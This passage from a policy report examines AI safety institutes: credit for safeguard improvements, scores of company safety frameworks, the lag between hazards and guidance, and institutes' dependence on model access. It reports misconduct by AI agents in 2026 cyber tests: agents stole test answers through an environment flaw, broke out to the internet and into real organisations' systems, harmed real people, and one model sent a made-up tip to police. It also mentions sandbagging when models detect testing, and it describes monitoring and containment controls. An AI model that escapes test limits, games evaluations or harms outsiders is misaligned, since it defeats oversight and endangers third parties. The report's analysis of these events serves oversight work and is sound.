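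Some of that discovery was AISI's own work, but its share cannot be separated out from the figures. The companies that worked most closely with AISI on biological safeguards were also spending heavily on them for their own reasons. AISI had tested every system in the data, including those that remained easy to break, so testing was not enough by itself. The data include no comparison group of models that no institute tested. If the time needed to break such models had risen from 10 minutes to 2 hours over the same period, the ordinary improvement would be 12-fold, and the institutes could account for at most the remaining factor of 3.5. If it had also reached 7 hours, none of the improvement could be credited to the institutes.

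### Has harm fallen?

Nobody has shown that the institutes have reduced the harm done by AI. The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard is an imperfect measure of harm. The Trends Report warns that the fact that a model answers a question does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The UK government says that the findings come from controlled tests and do not assess AI's current real-world risks.

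The worst harms are so rare that a few years without one would not show whether the institutes' work had prevented any. More common harms, such as stolen accounts, would provide better evidence. Repairing the ChatGPT Agent flaws may well have prevented some thefts, but only if criminals would have found the same flaws, which CAISI's specialists had nearly dismissed. Any estimate of the harm prevented should also subtract harm caused by testing. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended limits of recent cyber evaluations by two outside partners.

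### How good are the published safety frameworks?

Besides product repairs, safety institutes may also have influenced company policy. Many developers now publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they will watch for and what they will do if a model develops them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these documents share several features, such as a timetable for tests and some form of oversight, but differ in the risks they cover. Nvidia's and Cohere's, for example, focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophes.

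*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. For each criterion, they gave each company a mark, supported it with quotations and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

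A company would score 51%, the "peer ceiling", if it copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion from whichever competitor had made it.

| Area | What the framework should contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | Protections, and proof that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | Ways to find known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
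| Analysis of risk | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |

Governance has the largest gap, and it is also the area where companies could most easily borrow from one another and from older industries. Only Anthropic described anything like a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. For analysis, even the best commitments in the industry add up to only 28%, which suggests that companies may not yet know how to do it well. If so, a hub that worked out methods would be more useful to them than one that told them to copy one another.

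Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so outsiders could not show that a company had broken its promise. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for dangers they had not already thought of, and their protections against losing control of an AI system were mostly descriptions of research they hoped to do. Many also reserved the right to decide later on important steps, such as whether to pause development.

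These low marks partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field will compare poorly with industries that have decades of practice. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and their marking involved judgement.

### More recent grades, and what companies actually do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more caution about advanced AI, grades companies on their practices as well as their documents. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. One of the seven, David Krueger, had been a founding research director at AISI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

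The leading companies' overall marks barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67 out of 4, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. In July they had 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its mark dropped by 0.03, which is too small a difference to mean anything when the marks are averages of experts' opinions.

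Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The prisoner's dilemma would predict roughly this result, since pausing alone is among the most commercially damaging things a developer can promise. The companies kept the less demanding parts of their frameworks, and several published longer versions.

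Developers' conduct can be better or worse than their written commitments. OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5, classing the model as highly capable in biology and adding the required protections, but OpenAI itself judged those protections sufficient, with one known jailbreak still unrepaired. The July index recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the internal safety group that advises on such decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI paused the testing and release of some models later in 2026, after both had weakened their written pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that public reassurance did not match commercial behaviour at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it treats stated commitments as a poor guide to practice.

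The scores are therefore very weak evidence about the institutes. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with an ideal drawn from other industries, not with the institutes' advice. Beaumont lists Anthropic, which scored highest, and Cohere, which scored lowest, among AISI's collaborators. Cohere builds less powerful models, so it may have had less reason to write a detailed plan for catastrophes. Still, its low score is some evidence against the view that a partnership with AISI produces a strong framework.

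### Where the frameworks came from

Companies began writing safety frameworks before governments specifically asked for them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, about six weeks before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too.

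At most, then, the Seoul summit accounts for nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, and for later revisions of the other three. That would still be a considerable effect. Some of the nine companies might have followed Anthropic's example without a summit, but several had shown no sign of doing so, and a public promise with a deadline plausibly prompted them to start. AISI was only months old in May 2024 and studied the frameworks afterwards. The credit belongs mainly to the governments that organised the summits, because a government without an institute could have asked for the same promise.

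Legal requirements are now replacing voluntary commitments. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework. According to the July index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

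The Californian rule could discourage companies from making specific commitments. A company that promises a specific test before every release can be fined for skipping it, whereas one that says it "may consider" testing has promised almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Until a court or regulator settles this, cautious lawyers will prefer vague wording, which could lower future scores even if companies take more care. An institute could help by writing model commitments precise enough to enforce, which legislators could then require of every company.

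### Studies that would settle more

The easiest improvement would be for an institute and a developer each to give a third party a sealed list of the flaws they know about in a new model, before the institute reports any to the developer. If the developer lists 20 flaws and AISI lists 12, with 9 on both lists, then AISI has added three, and everyone can see which three and how serious they are.

The lists would also help to estimate how many flaws both sides missed. The developer found 9 of AISI's 12, or 75%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, the 20 it found are about 75% of the total, so the total is about 27. The two lists together contain 23, so both sides missed about four. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws.

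Staggered testing could come closer to showing whether the developer would have found AISI's three extra flaws a week later, which sealed lists cannot show. A developer's safeguards cover many types of harmful request, and an institute rarely has time to test them all before release. It could randomly choose some to test before release and leave the rest until two months after. On release day, a separate team that does not know which types have been tested would measure how long it takes to defeat the safeguards for each. Since the tested and untested types would be compared within the same product, differences between companies would not distort the result. The most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, should be excluded from the random selection and always tested before release.

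This would take a fair number of releases. Suppose each type of request tested early is paired with one tested late, and that luck alone would make the two times differ by more than a factor of four in about a third of pairs. The researchers would then need about 33 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the time needed. With two pairs from each release, that means 17 releases, or roughly a year's work at the rate AISI tested models up to 2025. Detecting a tenfold effect would take only about six pairs. The method would tend to underestimate the institute's influence, because a repair for one type of request often strengthens the defences against others.

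If the team gives up on breaking a safeguard after, say, 40 hours, the researchers should record the time needed to break it as more than 40 hours, not as exactly 40. The kind of model used in the study of software patches can handle such cases.

Researchers outside government could make a simpler comparison without anyone's permission. A university team could buy access to new models as they come out and measure how long the same experts take to break each model's safeguards, under the same time limit. The team would publish the times but not the attacks. Including models from developers that no institute tests would provide the comparison group that the Trends Report lacks. The results would be less conclusive than those of a random draw, because the developers would still differ in money and skill.

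## How far do hubs lag behind the technology?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, changing the technology would be cheap, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

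The second half of the dilemma applies to some AI systems more than others. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user overnight. But if it has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described a related "pacing problem" in a 2011 book he co-edited. Technology develops faster and faster while legislatures, regulators and courts still follow slow procedures, so the law increasingly fits an older version of the technology. Faster institutions would reduce the pacing problem but not solve Collingridge's, because a quick regulator can still act before anyone understands the technology's effects.

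A hub can help with both, since its research may reveal effects earlier and it can publish without waiting for a vote. But hubs have delays too. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, told The New York Times that the speed of the technology, compared with that of the institutions that must respond, keeps her up at night. In October 2026 the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge while a model is still in development.

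### Seven stages and a formula

The lag is the time from when a hazard appears to when companies use the practice recommended for it. Suppose a new model can find its way out of a sealed test environment. Someone has to notice this, and testers have to get access to the model and measure how often it happens. The hub then drafts advice, consults other people and publishes it. Finally, companies have to adopt the advice, which may take longer than all the earlier stages together.

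If a measure of capability doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, task length grew by a factor of about 3.4 in the seven months between the Network's first consensus and its July guidance. Over three months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7.

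The doubling time is uncertain. For cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports estimates of 8 months, made in November 2025, and 4.7 months, made in February 2026. Two later models exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 12 months |
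|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic, June 2026) | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |

A practice does not become 3.4 times worse when task length grows 3.4 times. Suppose a company has someone read an AI agent's logs every evening. Improvements in the agent's abilities barely affect this precaution as long as the agent would need several days to do serious damage, but the precaution is nearly useless once the agent can do that damage in an afternoon. Other practices, such as keeping the final test questions apart from those used for tuning, do not depend on task length. The doubling times also come mostly from software and cyber tasks, and a model's ability to persuade a voter or advise a patient may improve at a different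 rate.

For a practice that does fail at some level of capability, a small extension of the formula gives its useful life. If the practice stops working when task length has grown k times since the hub began its work, it will be useful for

d × log₂(k) − L

months after publication, where log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to grow k times. With d at 4, a practice that can survive eightfold growth lasts 12 months. A hub that needs seven months to publish it leaves companies five months to use it. A practice that fails after a single doubling lasts only four months, so the same hub would publish it three months too late.

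Hubs also need to act before downloadable models catch up with closed ones. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A hub that first sees a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model may therefore have only four to seven months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability and remove its safeguards. After that, advice to the closed model's developer is still useful, but it no longer covers everyone with access to the ability.

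### Testing a model in six days

The table gives the length of some delays from 2026 and how much task length would grow during each if it doubled every four months. The periods start at different points and some overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| From the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to AISI's test results | 6 days | 1.03 times |
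| From AISI's discovery of its own testing incident to its report on new controls | 65 days | 1.4 times |
| From a model's false tip to the police to its detection | 72 days | 1.5 times |
| From a breach of an Australian government system to OpenAI's notice | 84 days | 1.6 times |
| From an American workshop on AI incidents to guidance on them | 155 days | 2.4 times |
| From the same workshop to NIST's report on it | Nearly 6 months | About 2.7 times |

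The shortest delay was for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

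AISI could work this quickly because it had been building cyber tests since 2023. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

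Publishing test results is also quicker than developing a new practice. AISI advised organisations worried about Mythos to install security updates, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep thorough logs. Security specialists have recommended these measures for years, so AISI could warn people without first developing new advice, although it said that AI could also help defenders.

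Developers can lengthen the lag by withholding a model. In September 2026, AISI faced losing its early access to new American models, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). But *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Washington had reversed its request to the developers by mid-October.

### From the July incidents to American guidance

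In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had exploited weaknesses in the test environment and taken the test answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. At the end of the month Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments, according to The Indian Express.

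On 16 October three American agencies issued guidance on such incidents: NIST, working through CAISSI; the National Security Agency, which runs electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices in five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

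The guidance came out about three months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for three government agencies writing together. But NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, and ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance, published about five months later, builds on it. NIST's report on the workshop did not appear until November, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Publishing the guidance first was sensible, because companies needed the advice more than a record of the discussion.

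The agencies probably also saved time by consulting fewer people. The public had 60 days to comment on NIST's draft on benchmark tests. For the October guidance, ExecutiveGov mentions feedback from a task group in NIST's AI consortium, whose members work on the abilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Such a group knows the subject and can respond quickly, but it is less likely to represent the people a runaway agent might harm.

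That may have affected what the agencies wrote. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while about half of the incidents reached outsiders. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so he has a reason to stress what they lack. The omission is real but less serious than he suggests, because a developer's precautions also protect outsiders. Advice for outsiders could follow in a second document, and waiting for both would have delayed the first.

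The same article shows how long the noticing stage can be. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's intrusion 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. These delays have different causes, since a company may know about an incident well before it tells anyone. The effect on a hub is much the same, because it cannot start work on a hazard it has not heard about.

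Nobody has yet measured how many companies follow the October guidance. The National Law Review article predicts that the guidance will become a standard for judging whether a company has acted reasonably, and that its definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. That is plausible, and it would give companies a reason to adopt voluntary advice before any regulator required it.

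### AISI changes its own practice

AISI had its own incident that summer. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that on 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Some of the AI agents had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations without being told to. AISI disclosed the incident about a week later and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

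On 1 October the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reconsidered the design of its tests and their environments. The institute could now resume most of its testing, although some of the security work was unfinished.

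AISI took 65 days to get from the discovery to the report on the new controls, less than half the time the American agencies took to get from their workshop to their guidance. AISI could move faster because it developed the new practice for its own use, so it did not need to ask for access, hold a consultation or persuade anyone else to change. A company can do the same after its own incident, which is one reason good practice often begins inside a company. Other organisations benefit only if the company publishes what it did, as AISI has started to do.

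Because of the pause, everyone who relied on AISI's riskiest tests had to wait about two months for new results. AISI continued some of its other work on dangerous behaviour. It published a study of an OpenAI model's unauthorised attacks in simulations on 28 September (listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*) and an analysis of why Anthropic's model had misbehaved in the July incident on 23 October. If several hubs had been able to run the same tests safely, one hub's pause would have delayed everyone less.

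### Tests that become too easy, or too expensive

A hub can also fall behind because its tests no longer measure what they used to. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other large cyber simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower". By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three.

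The improvement from three to six could easily be luck. Two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI can learn more from the result on Cooling Tower, because even one success proves that a model can do the task. But Cooling Tower is also no longer a test that every model fails, only weeks after it seemed out of reach.

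AISI's cyber simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute warned in April that undefended environments would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and planned to build defended ones. The problem extends beyond cyber tests. In a METR (2026) note on measuring ability, one author observed that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful as models get very good.

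Harder tests usually cost more to run. An agent given a larger token budget can explore more approaches, recover from mistakes and finish longer tasks. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable agents appear, which tasks they can solve and how fast the leading models seem to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25%, and that newer models gained disproportionately. A hub that keeps using last year's budget will therefore underestimate new models most, and may not notice a dangerous ability until months after it appears.

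AISI let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos was still improving at that limit. Ten attempts at the limit would use a billion tokens, which at an invented price of $10 per million would cost $10,000 for one model on one simulation. The Decoder adds that the tokens needed increase with the time a human expert would take. If they increase in proportion, and tests have to lengthen as fast as the tasks models can complete, the cost would double every four months at constant prices. It would reach $80,000 after one year and $640,000 after two, which is more than 6% of the American centre's annual budget. Falling prices would slow this growth, perhaps by a lot, but a hub would also have to pay people to design and check the longer tasks.

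The AI Security Institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It has also released a tool that stops a test early once the result is precise and continues while it is uncertain. This saves money on the easy parts, but the uncertainty is largest for a model's rare successes on very long tasks. The institute's earlier *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. A hub with little money may have to test fewer models properly and say openly that it has not tested the rest.

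### When the method already exists

A faster hub would make little difference if companies already had the right advice and did not follow it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is common. According to its summary, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. The report came out of a meeting in Singapore in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes.

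Suppose known methods could have prevented 14 of 20 incidents, and the other six needed new research. A hub that immediately solved all six research problems and persuaded every company to use the solutions would prevent six incidents. A hub that did no research but persuaded companies to use the known methods properly in half of the 14 cases would prevent seven.

The claim deserves some caution because the summary does not say how many incidents the contributors had in mind, or how they decided that an incident was preventable. It is also easier to name the right precaution after an accident than to choose it beforehand from many possible ones. The report was based on a meeting in May, so it could take little account of the incidents disclosed in July.

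Those incidents still fit the claim fairly well. Anthropic blamed its three incidents on configuration mistakes. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. Restricting such access and monitoring a system while it runs are both old ideas in computer security. The Hugging Face case fits less well because, according to Mint, the agents used a previously unknown flaw. Nobody could have patched it in advance, although closer monitoring might have caught the agents sooner.

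AISI's incident also shows why people skip known precautions. A test without internet access is safer for outsiders but less like a real attack, so it may underestimate what a model could do. A hub could usefully study how much realism to give up for safety, which the well-known advice to "restrict internet access" does not settle.

Slow adoption explains more of the delay for some problems than for others. For sexual images of children, Bengio and colleagues write that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. For models that detect that they are being tested and may then perform below their ability, they call for research because no dependable method exists. Some of their ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents come with usable tools, but work on groups of interacting agents is at an early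 stage. A hub could sort its advice in the same way, then fund research on problems that lack a method and use its influence to get existing methods adopted.

### Shortening the lag

Hubs can save the most time by doing work before they need it. AISI had its cyber tests ready when Mythos arrived, and NIST had held its workshop before the July incidents. A hub can waste effort by preparing for the wrong hazard, as Collingridge would have expected. But much of the preparation is useful for several hazards. Examples include secure places to test models, contracts for access, and lists of experts who can comment within a week.

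A hub can also publish interim guidance. This should include its date, the models the authors tested and the evidence that would change their minds, so that readers can tell when the advice no longer fits. Suppose six companies would each gain 1 unit of benefit a year from a practice that stops being useful two years from now, whenever the hub publishes it. If the hub publishes after seven months, the companies gain 8.5 units in total. If it also publishes an interim version that is 80% as good after three months, they gain another 1.6 units. The interim version is therefore worthwhile if each company loses less than about 0.27 units, or roughly three months' benefit, by switching to the final one. Interim guidance suits practices that are cheap to change, such as a reporting form, better than those that require new equipment.

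Companies may treat an interim document as final, or ignore it and wait for the final version. Waiting is reasonable when switching is expensive. A hub can reduce both problems by marking the parts it expects to change.

Scheduled revision limits how old published advice gets. If a hub takes seven months to write each revision and publishes one a year, the evidence behind its advice is 19 months old just before the next edition appears. Writing each revision in three months would reduce this to 15 months. Publishing twice a year would reduce it to 13, even if each revision still took seven months to write. Publishing more often can therefore help more than writing faster, if the hub has enough staff to work on overlapping editions.

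Many official documents go much longer without a revision. NIST published the second revision of its main guide to computer security incidents in 2012 and the third in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to adapt the guide to AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and to set up a standing group of outsiders to identify new problems. The group may matter more than any one revision because it could tell NIST about a problem between editions.

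Scheduled reviews alone are not enough in a field where a test can go from unsolved to solved in a few weeks. A hub could also promise to review its advice after events such as a model passing a test that none had passed before, or an incident at a company that was following the advice. Such an incident would be especially informative because it would suggest that the recommended practice itself had failed. This trigger depends on companies reporting incidents promptly, which they often did not do in 2026.

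The best protection against lag is to write practices that do not depend on a particular level of capability. The rule "Give an agent only the access it needs for its task" comes from 1970s computer security and applies to far stronger agents than today's. A fixed number goes out of date much sooner. DCOD's example of a limit for agent tests was 500,000 weighted tokens, and AISI's limit for its cyber simulation was 100 million. The two figures are based on different ways of counting tokens, but the gap is wide enough to show why a hub should avoid recommending a single number. It could instead ask evaluators to report scores at several token budgets and say whether scores were still rising at the largest budget.

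Advice stated as a general principle can become too vague to check. For example, a company can claim to give its agents only the access they need while giving them broad access. A hub can keep the principle in a document that rarely changes and put the specific settings, such as which connections to block, in a dated annex that staff update every few months. Buyers and insurers could then write the principle into multi-year contracts and require suppliers to follow the latest annex.

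## What happens when a hub depends on companies and governments?

A hub can keep its advice current only if it can examine new models and is free to publish what it finds. In most countries companies decide whether a hub sees a model before release, because no law requires them to show it. The British institute had trouble getting access to models in 2026. Governments pay for the hub and can tell its staff to keep their results private, and that same year the American centre struggled to get permission to publish.

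Dependence on companies can distort a hub's results even if nobody pressures its testers. Suppose three of ten new models have a serious flaw, and their makers withhold two of them from testing. The hub will find a serious flaw in one of the eight models it tests, or about 13%, when the true figure is 30%.

### The models AISI could not test

On 16 June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, AISI had not tested it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Kelly reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its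 pre-release testing. But AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked them not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. That seems to conflict with AISI's early access to Astra, unless the American testers had finished first. Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly.

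On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Politico's sources described a request, so Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* overstated the evidence in saying that the Trump administration had "blocked" testing bodies outside the US.

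| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Letter from AISI's director | Confirmed |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its launch | The same letter | Confirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Unnamed sources in Politico | Reported |
| The White House dropped that request | The Telegraph | Reported |
| AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Statement by the minister | Confirmed |
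| AISI has the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models | The minister's general remark about the latest models | Unclear |

The last row matters because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model the minister named was Google's. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he did say that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to models before release. This suggests that ministers saw a real risk of losing access.

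British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to the Financial Times, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for a harsh report. A developer may also have no choice about withdrawing access. Earlier in 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes. A British institute can therefore lose access even when it has an excellent relationship with the company. Narayan warned that a country dependent on foreign technology cannot assume that any access arrangement will last.

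Security is a more legitimate reason for withholding a model, because every outside tester is another place from which someone could steal it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this risk should not stop important tests. It recommends that developers and testers agree on levels of access, from sending the model questions to inspecting its inner workings, and on controls for each level, such as time limits. Common rules would make it harder to use security as a vague excuse, but they would not help against a government that wants its own testers to go first.

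OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to listen to AISI's warnings. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that they told a British parliamentary committee how they would respond if AISI or the intelligence services found a model dangerous. OpenAI said it could pause the model's training or release, and Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. They added that they do not always control models that other companies host. The promise also offers little protection against a model that AISI has not seen, since AISI would have no evidence to present.

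### An American tester that stopped reporting in public

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director of the American centre, CAISI, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI still had no permanent head, with the head of NIST acting as its director.

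On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the centre test new models before release. Within about a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. His office also reportedly asked companies to hold back models from Britain.

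OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power, which is some evidence that developers value the centre's technical work. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a familiar tester to security officials who might delay its releases.

CAISSI has stopped publishing reports on how particular models perform. These are the reports most likely to embarrass a company and most useful to a hospital choosing between chatbots. The Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad, because the centre took part in the October guidance on AI incidents and NIST has continued to issue drafts on testing.

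Private partners can publish some of this information. In October, Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. This work is valuable, but Scale is not a neutral substitute for a public tester, because it sells services to AI developers and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

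The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a story in The Information, says that three senior officials from the centre were to move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. These accounts rely on unnamed people and differ in detail, but both describe this shift.

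### Can closeness to power help?

Some people argue that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence where it was. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's new models a few days before the government restricted them, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which was made by people the president listens to. Technical staff who work for the same White House might at least be present when the next such decision is discussed.

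Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worried in the Associated Press article that officials who treat model safety as a national security matter may neglect consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

An institute can be close to government and still publish. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI publishes many of its results. The American arrangement is more worrying because Cairncross would oversee the testers and has reportedly told them to stop publishing. By November the centre's budget had not risen, so its closeness to government had not yet brought the promised money.

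The White House has also kept its testing rules private. The executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Officials finished a framework by August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that they had not released it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

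On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The records total 60 pages and include the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal and adds that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

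The government claimed exemptions that cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal advice. Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions but harder to justify for the review procedure. Telling a company's customers who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how the company can appeal would not reveal any test questions.

In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators called the process a "black box" and warned that customers who fear suddenly losing access may choose Chinese models instead. They asked for a law that sets out the process in public.

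### How AES earned trust

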